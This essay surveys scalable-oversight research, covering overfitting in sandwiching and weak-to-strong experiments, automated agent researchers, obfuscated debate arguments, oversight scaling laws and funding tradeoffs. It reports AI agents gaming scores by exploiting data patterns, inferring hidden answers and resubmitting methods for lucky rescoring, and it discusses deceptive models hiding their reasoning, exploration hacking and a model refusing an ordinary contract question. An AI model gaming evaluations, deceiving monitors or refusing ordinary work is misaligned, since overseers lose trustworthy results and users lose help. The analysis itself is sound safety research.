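An oversight method can do well in an experiment because it suits only that experiment. Researchers usually try a version, look at the score, change something and try again, as the outer loop of sandwiching requires. Each time, they keep whatever worked with that experiment's questions, judge and pair of models. Some of these changes will improve oversight, but others will have raised the score only through luck or a quirk of the setup, and selecting for those is called overfitting.

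When a method overfits to the test setup, even its scores against the answer key improve, so the failure appears only when someone uses the method elsewhere. This differs from a model learning to fool its overseer during training, which a researcher with an answer key can detect.

*cua-speedrun* (2026) contains an example of overfitting from outside oversight research. A coding agent had to predict a model's score on 107 computer tasks from the model's results on 32 of them. The agent had data from six models and revised its method each time it saw the prediction error. Over 34 candidate methods, the error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 points to 4.00.

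### How the best of many looks better by chance

Suppose that researchers try 100 oversight methods that are all equally good, each making overseers right 70% of the time. They test each method on 500 questions. The standard error of a score is then

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 500) ≈ 0.0205,

or about two percentage points. The highest of 100 independent scores will on average lie about 2.5 standard errors above the true value, so the winner will seem to be 75.1% accurate. If unaided overseers score 60% and the ceiling is 80%, every method has a true PGR (the share of that gap it closes) of 0.50, but the winner appears to reach 0.76.

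| Equally good methods tried | Expected score of the best (%) | Its apparent PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 73.2 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 75.1 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 76.6 | 0.83 |

On new questions, the winner's expected score would fall back to 70%. The effect is smaller when all the methods face the same questions, because some of the luck affects them all alike. If the correlation between their scores is 0.5, the best of 100 gains 3.6 points by chance instead of 5.1. Using four times as many questions would halve either gain.

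Testing on more questions from the same dataset doesn't help if a method relies on a quirk that holds across the whole dataset. If the longer answer is usually right, for instance, a method that favours long answers will do well on any number of those questions.

The damage varies in practice. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which AI agents entered machine-learning competitions. Choosing each agent's final entry by its hidden test score, instead of by the score that had guided the search, would have raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Part of that difference is luck, since this method favours entries that happened to do well on the test. On the other hand, *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) examines why ordinary machine-learning research overfits less than such repeated testing would allow.

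### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Weak-to-strong experiments, in which a large model trains on a small model's labels, are easy to overfit because researchers can repeat them hundreds of times at little expense. The small model only provides labels, whereas an overseer in a debate would question the large model and read its arguments. Researchers hope the large model has already learned enough about the task to infer the intended behavior from the labels without copying their errors.

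Burns and colleagues found that this worked much better on some tasks than on others. On standard language tests, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap, but they usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Rewarding students during training for confidence in their own predictions raised the median PGR on the language tests from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and the largest student. It made the results slightly worse for smaller students.

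Burns and colleagues checked their methods against the correct answers many times during development. To limit overfitting, they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of this process until they had settled on their methods.

EleutherAI repeated the experiment with open models of 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. The basic effect appeared on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement, but none of the group's modifications helped consistently. The confidence reward did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21, but the average gain was not significant (*p* = 0.135). This agrees with the original finding that the reward matters little at these model sizes. Testing it only on GPT-4 would have led researchers to overestimate how widely it applies.

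### Nine agents working on one score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic study from April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to AI agents. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The researchers chose these small open models because the student was much more capable than the teacher and each training run took less than two hours. The main task was to decide which of two chatbot answers was better.

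Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods:

- training on all the teacher's labels
- training only on the labels the teacher was confident about
- drawing out the student's own judgements without using labels
- training the student to write critiques that help the teacher

The best of these reached a PGR of 0.23.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days, or 800 hours in total. Each had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting direction, and they shared their findings and code. They could submit predictions for scoring any number of times. They reached a score of 0.97, and the work cost about $18,000. In a separate run without assigned directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score.

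Several of the successful methods work out which of the teacher's labels to trust. One reached 0.78 by estimating how likely the teacher is to be wrong on each example and combining the teacher's label with the student's preference. Another reached 0.75 by keeping the half of the examples whose labels best fit the student's internal representation of the data, on the assumption that examples with similar representations should have similar labels.

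The comparison with the two researchers is uneven because the agents put in far more hours and could invent new methods. The agents also scored their 0.97 on the same test set they had been working to improve on. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions effectively made it a validation set, meaning data used to choose between methods.

Some agents gamed the score. They used patterns in the data that gave away answers without the teacher, repeatedly kept whichever random variation scored best, and inferred some of the hidden answers from the scores they received. The researchers had predicted none of this, and the agents found new tricks after the researchers tried to block the old ones. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers detected and disqualified these entries, but that doesn't remove overfitting in entries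 that didn't cheat.

### What carried over and what didn't

The researchers then applied two of the methods to new tasks, judging whether mathematical solutions and computer programs were correct. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but scored below zero on code.

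The method also scored 0.94 on mathematics, which luck on the chat questions would not explain, so at least some of the improvement was real. The researchers next tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system and its data on which answers people find helpful. The gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise. The announcement describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as the label-correcting method that had scored 0.78. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the method that scored 0.97 would have worked.

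Wen, Qiu and colleagues think the cause was that the student's own preferences on the production data weren't clear enough to correct the labels, as the method requires. They had asked the model to choose A or B immediately, and suspect that letting it reason first would have helped.

This explanation is compatible with overfitting. The agents had developed the method with a model and a dataset where the quick A-or-B question worked, and the question stopped working when both changed. The other method failed on code for a similar reason, since it relied on the student's untrained judgements, which were much weaker there. Dependence on the original setup is therefore a better explanation than luck. The labels may have mattered too, because the agents had worked with a tiny model's mistakes, and production labels may be wrong in other ways. A single noisy trial also can't rule out a small real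 gain.

Two experiments would help distinguish these explanations. If the method worked on Sonnet 4 once the model could reason first, the weak signal probably caused the earlier failure. If the method did worse on new chat examples with the original two models, its first score was partly due to luck.

### Why the August methods held up better

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* reported methods that carried over more widely, though for a different problem with no weak overseer. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and obeying instructions hidden in documents. Teams of five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours, and all but one team proposed more than 150 methods.

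The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. For all ten behaviours, the model trained with the top method also outscored the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods, then tested their choices with Petri, a tool in which one model tries to provoke the bad behaviour in conversation and a judge model scores the result. The trained models almost always did better than the untrained ones, and the methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. On deception, the reported run closed 82% of the gap, which was typical, since Anthropic gives an average of 85% over several runs.

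The agents had much less access to the test than in April. They submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test questions. They described each method before learning its result and couldn't change the description afterwards. They also had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once. The overall score was a geometric mean, which falls to zero if a method brings no improvement on one of them.

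The researchers tested the effect of using several benchmarks. When a team working on hidden instructions could see its score on only one benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap there. On the two other benchmarks that had guided the search in the main experiment, it closed −11.9% and 2.0%. It closed 69.4% on InjecAgent, which the main experiment had kept hidden, so anyone who checked only InjecAgent would have concluded that the method worked broadly. In a similar test on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), three teams each improved on their own benchmark, but their winning methods produced almost no average change on the benchmarks they hadn't used.

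The August methods got better results partly because of safer design and partly because their test was easier, since beating an untrained model on public benchmarks is easier than improving a production system. When the researchers let Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, it closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model. But they measured this with the same kind of Petri audit that had guided the search, so the result is weak evidence that the improvement would carry over.

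There were signs of overfitting in August as well. On Petri's deception measure, where lower is better, the untrained model scored 7.5 out of 10. Training with a method near the middle of the ranking lowered the score to 5.4, and training with the winning method lowered it to 5.7. On hidden instructions, the score fell from 8.7 to 2.5 with a mid-ranked method and to 2.1 with the winner. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks, or the small models themselves, may have reached their limits. The same pattern would appear if the winner had been selected by luck, and four methods for each of two behaviours are too few to tell which explanation is right.

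The researchers also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping to get a higher score by chance, deliberately exploiting the selection effect calculated above. None of the 39 were among the reported methods.

### Safeguards and their costs

The most useful protection is a set of test tasks that nobody uses until the method is final. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) set aside 107 of 258 recordings of Quran recitation, told the agents that a hidden set existed, and had the experimenters do the final scoring. This made 41% of the data unavailable for development, which is a serious loss where good questions are scarce. Such a split also detects overfitting only to particular examples, not to quirks of the source, because those appear in both parts.

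Test questions from a different source are a better check, but they may share the same quirk. In the April study, methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also did well on test questions from another source or difficulty level. Wen, Qiu and colleagues therefore recommend developing methods on several kinds of task and testing them on entirely new ones.

Using several judges and model families makes it harder for a method to depend on one of them. But with three judges and three pairs of models, every candidate method needs nine tests. The models should also come from different developers where possible. In August, Claude models proposed the methods, checked the code, and ran and judged the Petri audits, so they may have had the same blind spots.

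Limits on scoring have to be strict to suppress gaming. Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that a cap worked only when it allowed around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under looser caps, agents kept gaming the score by budgeting their submissions more carefully. A limit that low also deprives honest researchers of the feedback they need to improve a method.

If people will do the overseeing, the final test needs people too. At the earlier figures of 350 judgements per method and $17.50 per judgement, comparing two methods would cost $12,250, about two thirds of what the agents' search cost in April. Researchers can afford this for one or two finalists. If they revise a method after a failed trial, the next trial needs new questions and preferably new participants, or it becomes another round of tuning.

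Reporting every attempt takes little effort when agents do the work, because their logs already include the failures. Readers can then judge how much of a winning score could be luck, which they can't do if they see only the winner. Checking the record takes more effort. A person who spent ten minutes on each of the 1,601 August methods would need about 267 hours to read all their descriptions.

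## Do the results carry over to superhuman systems?

Sandwiching tests oversight only where somebody can still check the answers. To conclude that a method would also work on a system that outdoes every expert, a researcher has to assume four things:

- The method works across the gap between today's overseers and today's models.
- The future gap will be of the same kind, only wider.
- Future models will behave under the method much as today's models do.
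- If the method fails, people will notice in time to do something about it.

The argument depends on all four assumptions. Someone who is 80% sure of each, given the ones before it, should be only 41% sure that the argument holds. A method might still work if an assumption is false, but the experiments would not be the reason to expect it to.

The experiments only partly support even the claim about today's gap. Debate has helped judges who couldn't see a text, and a critic kept a model's accuracy from collapsing during training. But people who questioned a single strong model usually did worse than they would have by accepting its answers.

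Today's models may also be too weak to show what the methods can do. Geoffrey Irving, who with Askell proposed testing debate on people in 2019, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that models can keep up an adversarial exchange for only a couple of turns before their accuracy decays. People can debate for hours and exchange dozens or hundreds of points. The models' weakness as debaters may therefore explain why Kenton and colleagues found that three rounds of debate were no better than one. Better debaters might make debate more useful, but they might also reveal problems that arise only in long arguments.

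### Concepts that no human has

In a sandwiching experiment, the overseers don't know the subject well, but other people do. When a layperson asks a chatbot about contract law, the chatbot can draw on thousands of explanations that lawyers and teachers have written for laypeople. If a future system works with concepts that no human has, it will have to invent its own explanations. Experiments that hide a story from the judge don't reproduce this problem at all, because the judge already has every concept the story requires.

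A system that could invent new concepts might also be good at teaching them to people, but the overseers would have to judge the teaching as well as the answer. Cotra thought AlphaGo Zero probably makes moves that even top players couldn't reliably recognise as good. A game of Go at least has a definite winner, whereas a new kind of medical treatment or economic policy would have no such clear test.

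John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected in response to Cotra's proposal that people may not know enough to ask the right questions. In his example, a person asks an AI for a fusion power generator. The design works but could easily be turned into a weapon, and the person never thought to ask about that. This failure can't occur in a multiple-choice experiment, because the researchers supply the question.

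Wentworth thinks we already have centuries of evidence on the problem. A business owner who needs a contract knows roughly what it should achieve but doesn't know the law, and the lawyer who writes it doesn't know what the owner wants. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also a legal expert would usually get a much better contract. Product designers and engineers have the same difficulty with each other.

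Cotra agreed with Wentworth that experts must stay completely out of the training process, and accepted that success might require new ideas. But Cotra thought that trying sandwiching could help produce those ideas, and that a successful attempt would look more impressive than ordinary training on human ratings.

The contract example is a fair warning, though we can't estimate the size of the shortfall from it. Most business owners get by with contracts they don't fully understand, but they also have protections that don't depend on understanding, such as the lawyer's reputation, professional rules and the courts. An overseer of a superhuman system may have no comparable protections.

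### Arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

Irving describes an obstacle that doesn't require any new concepts. Beth Barnes, whom Irving hired at OpenAI, ran debates between people about physics problems, with a judge who lacked the context to work out the answers. She found several ways the dishonest side could win and changed the procedure to stop each one, until she found one she couldn't stop.

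The dishonest debater would present a complicated argument for a false conclusion, and neither debater knew which part was wrong. The honest debater could only say that there must be a flaw somewhere. The dishonest one could then reply that an opponent who knew of a flaw would point it out, which left the judge with a plausible argument and no specific objection. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

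Suppose an argument has 50 steps, one of which is wrong, and none looks more suspicious than the others. An honest debater with time to examine five steps closely has a 10% chance of finding the mistake. If the debater finds nothing, the judge learns little, because the flawed argument would pass this check 90% of the time and a sound one would always pass.

More capable debaters could check more steps, but they could also build longer arguments, so it is unclear whether the problem would shrink as models improve. Irving told 80,000 Hours that every current approach to scalable oversight has a good chance of running into this problem beyond the point where people can supervise reliably. A model may be better at finding evidence for a claim than against it, and the wrong side wins if the missing evidence would have decided the question.

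Passing today's tests is little evidence that a method avoids this problem. Irving has written that later oversight experiments were too underpowered to detect it, and he wants more studies with people, as well as data sets designed to test for it. Experiments that use verified quotations, or that plant one mistake in a short solution, give an honest critic something definite to point to, which the honest debater in Barnes's experiments didn't have.

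### Being told to mislead and choosing to

Most oversight experiments show how well overseers resist a bad argument, but not when a model would make one unprompted, because researchers tell the model to defend a wrong answer. A model with its own reasons to mislead might answer honestly whenever it suspected that an expert would check.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed this kind of problem when they commented on a draft of Cotra's proposal in 2021. Yudkowsky was more positive than Cotra had expected. A system that searches for convincing answers may find ones that fool people. Sandwiching offered a way to study this, by building a system that doesn't fool gullible people and then having less gullible people check it.

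But Yudkowsky attached conditions. The system must be too weak to fool the people doing the checking, and it must not anticipate that they exist. Researchers also mustn't try too many times, since they might end up with a method that happens to pass, much as the agents in the April 2026 study tuned methods that later failed to transfer. Yudkowsky wanted researchers to list any such conditions that a successful experiment depended on. His list also included the conditions that the system couldn't model human psychology in detail, that the method had involved only a little optimisation, and that the AI's own actions hadn't changed the situations it would face after training.

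Hubinger distinguished the training process from the model it produces. The usual training algorithm makes small adjustments that increase the reward. Hubinger expected it to be "dumb enough" that a good overseer could mostly avoid being tricked by it, but thought that developers who had to outwit a deceptive model had probably already lost. Oversight should therefore keep training from producing such a model. If that is right, experiments with models that make mistakes but don't deceive resemble the important case more than they seem to. The oversight method would still have to work before a deceptive model emerged, and developers would need some way of knowing that one hadn't emerged already.

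Cotra found this use of oversight encouraging, but worried about rewarding a model for good results on the tools that inspect its internal workings, because the model may merely learn to produce those results. Cotra preferred to leave those results out of the reward. Hubinger agreed that this would be ideal but considered the risk manageable.

They also disagreed about which experiments would teach general lessons. Hubinger worried that getting good medical advice out of GPT-3 would mostly involve engineering specific to medicine, and would have preferred to ask researchers to make the model truthful. Cotra replied that a call for honesty would attract work on errors that people could easily notice themselves, whereas the hard part was getting a model to do better than its supervisors. This persuaded Hubinger that the idea was good, but he still worried that it would lead to a lot of useless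 product work.

### Good behaviour under new conditions

Oversight experiments can also mislead if a model behaves well in the situations that people supervised and differently elsewhere. Irving gave an example from Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind built around 2022. The researchers first trained it to answer factual questions without saying anything racist. When they also trained it to write poetry, its factual answers stayed free of racism, but it readily wrote racist poems.

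Irving has disagreed about this with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, since they both worked at OpenAI. By Irving's account, Amodei expected that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would keep behaving well as developers made it larger. Irving expects a sudden change somewhere between human-level and superhuman systems, in which case all the existing data would have come from before the change.

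The interviewer suggested that more capable models would generalise better than Sparrow did. Irving agreed that they might, but said that a recent Claude Fable model had refused to help with a question about a rental contract, apparently mistaking the question for a cyberattack. This one refusal shows that strong models can still misjudge ordinary situations, but it doesn't show how often they do so or whether they would do worse in a new kind of situation.

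Irving uses Go to give a more specific example of what could go wrong. A program that trains only against an opponent of fixed strength learns moves that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a strong player. Irving, once a good amateur, also played worse after too many games against weak opponents. An overseer whose ability stays fixed is like the weak opponent. The solver that Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained without a critic did much the same when it learned to impersonate the judge, which they noticed because they had the correct answers.

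### What superhuman persuasion means for judges

Some of Yudkowsky's conditions may already be hard to meet. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In a 2021 footnote, Cotra described a safer order of events, in which AI becomes superhuman at some kinds of engineering before it reaches human level at modelling and manipulating people. AI can be persuasive without a detailed model of each listener's mind, but the 2026 result still makes Cotra's safer order look unlikely.

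Experiments with human debaters, even skilled ones like those in the study by Michael and colleagues, no longer show the worst that a judge might face.

The result doesn't show that AI can convince judges of any claim, true or false, because a request for a donation has no correct answer and the person hearing it isn't trying to catch a mistake. Overseers depend on how much more convincing truthful arguments are than false ones. In Rahman and colleagues' study, truthful consultants convinced judges in about 84% of sessions and lying ones in 63%. If better persuaders raised these figures to 95% and 90%, and consultants were truthful half the time, judges' accuracy would fall from about 61% to 52.5%, even though truthful consultants had also become more convincing.

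In a debate, both sides would have the extra persuasive skill, so it might cancel out. Experiments could test this by having highly persuasive models argue both sides in front of people. The skill probably wouldn't cancel out if it consisted mostly of making false claims sound as good as true ones.

### Who would notice a failure

Without experts or an answer key, people would have to rely on weaker signs of failure, such as contradictions between answers, results that arrive later, or another model's review. These would catch many ordinary mistakes, but they are least likely to catch flawed work that looks right, is consistent with the system's other answers, and takes years to fail.

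One objection is that failures will start small, as with the models that already cheat on tests, so developers can correct them while little is at stake. Irving doubts that this is enough. A model that cheats in small ways today may lack only the ability to do something worse, and Irving sees no strong argument that it would start behaving well once it had that ability. Correcting the cheating that people notice may also leave undetected cheating in place.

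Yudkowsky thought that some insight into a system's thinking could provide "a couple of warning lights", although a sufficiently capable system could learn to hide its thoughts from that kind of inspection. Developers in a race might also see the warnings and carry on. Whether noticing a failure in time helps therefore depends partly on what developers are prepared to do about it, which an oversight experiment doesn't measure.

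### Extrapolating from oversight games

Engels, Baek and colleagues made the main attempt to put numbers on how oversight scales in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They treat oversight as a contest between an overseer and a more capable model that tries to get past it. Each player has an Elo rating, as in chess. If the overseer's rating is *O* and the other model's is *M*, the overseer wins with probability

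1 / (1 + 10^((*M* − *O*)/400)).

Equal players each win half the time. An overseer who is 400 points behind wins one time in 11, or 9.1%.

Greater general capability may help a model more in one contest than in another. The researchers therefore compared each model's rating in a contest with its general rating, which came from people's votes on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They described the relationship as a sloping line with a flat part at each end. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play at all, and above some higher level, further ability no longer helps.

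They tested this approach on a version of Nim, a simple game in which players remove objects from piles, and then applied it to four oversight games: debate, the social deduction game Mafia, a game about detecting backdoors in code, and a set of wargames. When the model being overseen had a general rating 400 points above the overseer's, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% with backdoors and 9.4% in the wargames. It was lower for wider gaps. The debate figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge choosing between two sides would be right half the time by guessing.

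The estimates allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. More steps make each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed. The table shows this tradeoff for invented contests with a total gap of 400 points, assuming that a model's contest rating rises by one point for each point of its general rating.

| Number of steps | Success if equally capable players are evenly matched (%) | Success if the overseer has a 400-point advantage at equal ability (%) |
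|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 57.7 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 52.0 |

Nesting helps only when the contest favours the overseer, and even then too many steps make oversight worse. An oversight method should therefore aim to make the overseer's job easier than the other model's, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one.

The curves rest on strong assumptions. They describe a model's general ability with one number, which comes from human votes and may stop reflecting ability once voters can't tell which answer is better. The Elo formula assumes that only the difference between ratings matters, so it can't account for a trick that works on overseers of any rating. The nested calculation multiplies the chances of success at each step, which treats the steps as independent. If all the models share a blind spot, a failure at one step makes failures at the others more likely. A model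 that gets through a step has only lost one game, which is little reason to trust it as the next overseer.

These assumptions could also make the estimates too pessimistic. Each contest is a single game under fixed rules, whereas a developer can inspect a model many times, combine several methods and give the overseer better tools. The percentages are most useful for comparing games and showing that success can fall quickly as the gap grows, but they are poor forecasts of what would happen with a superhuman system.

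### Tests that reproduce the difficult part

Researchers can also try to build the difficulty they fear into a test, instead of extending a curve. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, compares this to aerospace engineering. Engineers can't test every rocket part by launching it, so they put parts in chambers that imitate the pressure and temperature of space. Clymer calls a problem a "testbed" if it resembles making an AI system safe but is much easier to grade. Researchers use testbeds to evaluate how well developers' tools work, rather than how safe a particular system is.

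Developers could test whether honesty would extend to questions no human can answer by training a model only on questions that ten-year-olds can answer and checking whether it stays honest on questions that require a doctorate. They could test whether their tools would detect a deceptive model by having colleagues plant a hidden behaviour in a model, then using the tools to look for it. They could test the whole oversight process by training a model to delete a forbidden file without getting caught. The overseers would not know about the test, but a few developers would, and they could check whether the file was gone.

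Sandwiching is a testbed in this sense, and the feature it imitates is the overseers' lack of ability. Other tests could reproduce features it leaves out. One could test for Barnes's problem by using long arguments whose flaws even their writers can't locate, but whose conclusions a computer can check. Another could imitate the lack of an answer key by having a team decide, before anyone sees the key, whether its method worked and which answers it would be willing to use. The most interesting result would be how often a confident team was wrong.

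A testbed can fail to capture the difficulty it is meant to imitate. In one competition to find planted behaviours, most of the triggers were simple patterns, so a program that searched for them did well. Clymer considers many of the successful methods irrelevant to AI safety. Clymer also asks what makes the step from easy to hard questions similar to the step from human to superhuman ones. If nobody can say, researchers should test other kinds of change too, such as a new subject or a new persona. Varied tests make it less likely that a method passes because of one accidental feature, but they can still miss a difficulty that nobody has thought to imitate.

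### Passing and failing

Passing a test is good evidence that a method will scale to superhuman systems only if a method that won't scale would probably have failed. Suppose someone thinks a method has a 50% chance of scaling, and that methods that will scale pass the test 90% of the time. The table shows how much the result should change their estimate, depending on how often methods that won't scale also pass.

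| Test | Chance that a method that won't scale passes (%) | Belief after a pass (%) | Belief after a failure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary experiment | 70 | 56 | 25 |
| Testbed that reproduces the obstacle | 20 | 82 | 11 |

The percentages are invented, but bad methods could plausibly pass often when the obstacles appear only with stronger models. A failure is then more informative than a success, which barely raises confidence in the method.

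Whether a failure would carry over to stronger systems depends on its cause. If debate fails because the debaters lose track after two turns, stronger debaters may fix it, but they may not help if the honest side can't find the flaw in a long argument. The best evidence against a method is a failure that persists as researchers improve the models, the prompts and the judges. A pass is stronger evidence for a method when the test included something that had defeated earlier versions of it.

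### Yudkowsky and Irving in 2026

*Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records a 90-minute debate on these questions between Yudkowsky and Irving in August 2026 at ILIAD III, an alignment conference. Before turning to scalable oversight, they took turns stating beliefs they expected the other to reject, and raised a hand to show how strongly they disagreed. Yudkowsky said that superalignment (getting AI far more capable than people to do what they intend) was probably beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything much like them. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

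Irving told 80,000 Hours that no current method definitely works at scale, and that nobody can yet prove that one would, even in a simplified mathematical model. Irving hopes researchers can identify the obstacles in advance, through theory and small experiments designed to reproduce them, and then show which algorithms overcome them. Success may not require perfection. Irving thinks that if a model is already close enough to good behaviour when it begins to help supervise its successors, each generation might bring the next one closer, but that the models might also start slightly wrong and drift further away.

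In 2021, Yudkowsky was pessimistic partly because he thought researchers wouldn't find a simple and reliable solution soon enough, even if one existed. He pointed out that the field took decades to replace the sigmoid, a simple function inside neural networks, with an even simpler one that worked better. One reader replied that such discoveries are partly luck. Even if an insight takes decades on average, there might be a 10% to 20% chance of finding it within a few years, and more research would raise that chance.

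That reply depends on only one insight being missing. Another reader expected a clean solution to need several, which makes an early success much less likely. Since then, AI systems have begun to do research, and Irving is counting on them to speed up the theoretical work because a computer can check their proofs. A checked proof would settle whether a method works in the mathematical model, but people would still have to judge whether the model resembles the systems they want to oversee.

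## Using the evidence to decide what to fund

A laboratory or grantmaker with money for one more researcher-year could spend it on studies with people, tests that use only models, theory, or approaches to alignment other than oversight. An experiment uses part of the budget it is meant to guide, so as a guide to funding it is worth its cost only if some possible result would change what the funder does next. If a funder would back debate whatever a study found, the study can't improve that decision, though researchers may still learn something from it.

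### A worked example

Suppose a funder has ten researcher-years to give either to an oversight method or to theory. Theory is worth 1 per year, or 10 in total. The method is worth 20 if it helps people oversee stronger models and nothing if it doesn't. The funder gives it a 40% chance of helping, so its expected value is 8. Without more evidence, the funder should choose theory, and would switch only if the chance rose above 50%.

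If the funder could learn the truth for certain, the expected value would rise to 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10 = 14, so no test of this method can be worth more than four researcher-years.

The table uses invented probabilities to compare two imperfect tests. The model-only test is weak because people and models can respond differently to the same debates. Useless methods pass the human study 20% of the time, more than the usual 5% false-positive rate, because a real gain on the study's questions may not carry over to the work people need to oversee.

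| | Model-only test | Human study |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a helpful method passes (%) | 70 | 80 |
| Chance that a useless method passes (%) | 50 | 20 |
| Cost (researcher-years) | 0.1 | 1 |
| Belief that the method helps, after a pass (%) | 48 | 73 |
| Belief that the method helps, after a failure (%) | 29 | 14 |
| Expected value of the funder's choice, minus the cost of the test | 9.9 | 11.0 |

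The cheap test is a waste of money here, because the funder would choose theory whatever the result. Even a pass would leave the funder's belief just below 50%. The human study costs ten times as much, but a pass would change the funder's choice.

Weak tests mostly help funders who are already close to undecided. The model-only test can change the choice only for a funder whose starting belief is between about 42% and 63%, while the human study can change it for any funder who starts between 20% and 80%.

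The cheap test can still be useful as a filter. If the funder runs it first and pays for the human study only after a pass, the expected value is 10.96, almost the same as for going straight to the human study. Filtering becomes better once the human study costs more than about 1.1 researcher-years, assuming the two tests make unrelated mistakes.

The human study would also delay the funding decision. If that delay reduces the value of whatever the funder then supports by more than about 8%, the study is no longer worth running. Someone who thinks the work has to be finished within three years would lose a sixth of that time to a six-month study, unless some of the work could start in the meantime.

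### Practice, theory or policy

Cotra's 2021 case for sandwiching was largely that it would give researchers practice. Engineers usually learn by building prototypes, and Cotra expected the success of oversight to depend on details such as how researchers choose judges, train them and combine their answers. It would also be better to meet serious problems while models are too weak to cause a catastrophe and researchers have time to study them. The worked example leaves out the benefit of this practice, which a funder gets even when the result changes no decision. But Cotra thought most of the know-how would emerge anyway, so a funder should count only the value of having it sooner.

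The alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute chose its research problems by working backwards from a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) divides a case based on debate into claims that need different kinds of support. Theory has to show that debaters are honest at equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy. Experiments have to show that training has reached such a point. Training could fail to reach it because of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying the behaviour that training would reinforce. The case must also cover the model's use after training, since hundreds of answers that each look reasonable could together steer researchers away from a promising idea.

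*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers could solve outer alignment, the problem of giving training the right objective, if they had four things: debate, guarantees about exploration, a solution to obfuscated arguments (those in which nobody can find the flaw), and good human input. Sandwiching mostly tests the human input.

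A breakdown like this can show where another researcher-year would help most. If the four ingredients had chances of 90%, 80%, 60% and 30%, each given the ones before it, the whole case would have a 13% chance of holding. Raising the weakest from 30% to 40% would increase that to 17%, while raising the strongest from 90% to 100% would increase it only to 14%. But the weakest may also be the hardest to improve.

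Irving has since co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit that wants good reasons to expect that a superintelligent system will behave well before anyone decides to train one. Its founders plan to pursue many theoretical and experimental ideas at once, and they accept that all of them could fail. Irving told 80,000 Hours that there are several ways to "buy the future", or learn about superintelligence before it exists. AI companies mainly study their most capable models, whereas Resolution will rely more on theory and small experiments. A company would still have to adapt any algorithm Resolution recommended for use in its own systems. If Resolution finds only obstacles, its founders intend to publicize them forcefully, which they expect to be easier from outside a company.

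Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). That is a reason to fund several approaches, but only ones that could fail for different reasons. Funding three oversight protocols that all break down on obfuscated arguments does little to spread the risk.

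Yudkowsky, in the debate that gustaf transcribed, doubted that current institutions could solve the problem. In *The Problem*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, and they call for an aggressive policy response. A funder who agrees would probably pay for policy work whatever the next debate experiment found, but might still value experiments that could convince other people of the danger.

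### Letting AI do the research

AI agents could make researcher-years much cheaper, but only if people can tell whether the agents' work is good. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is most optimistic about research that people can check with experiments or formal methods. Research that tries to improve a number is the easiest to judge. Ordinary science is harder, but people have a good record of judging it. Their record is much weaker in conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting distant futures, where they mostly have to think through the arguments.

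Carlsmith would therefore automate the experimental work first and use it to improve ways of evaluating the rest, including scalable oversight. How far AI help can extend human judgement is an open question, and Carlsmith finds it hard to see how scalable oversight would let average crowd workers evaluate new research in string theory. People can also evaluate the process that produced a piece of research by studying how an AI system behaves on tasks they can check and predicting how it will behave on the others.

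Some of this automation has already happened in Anthropic's experiments with teams of agents. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes work of this kind but warns that its results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. If agents make model-only tests almost free, human researchers' time is probably better spent on studies with people and on deciding what to test.

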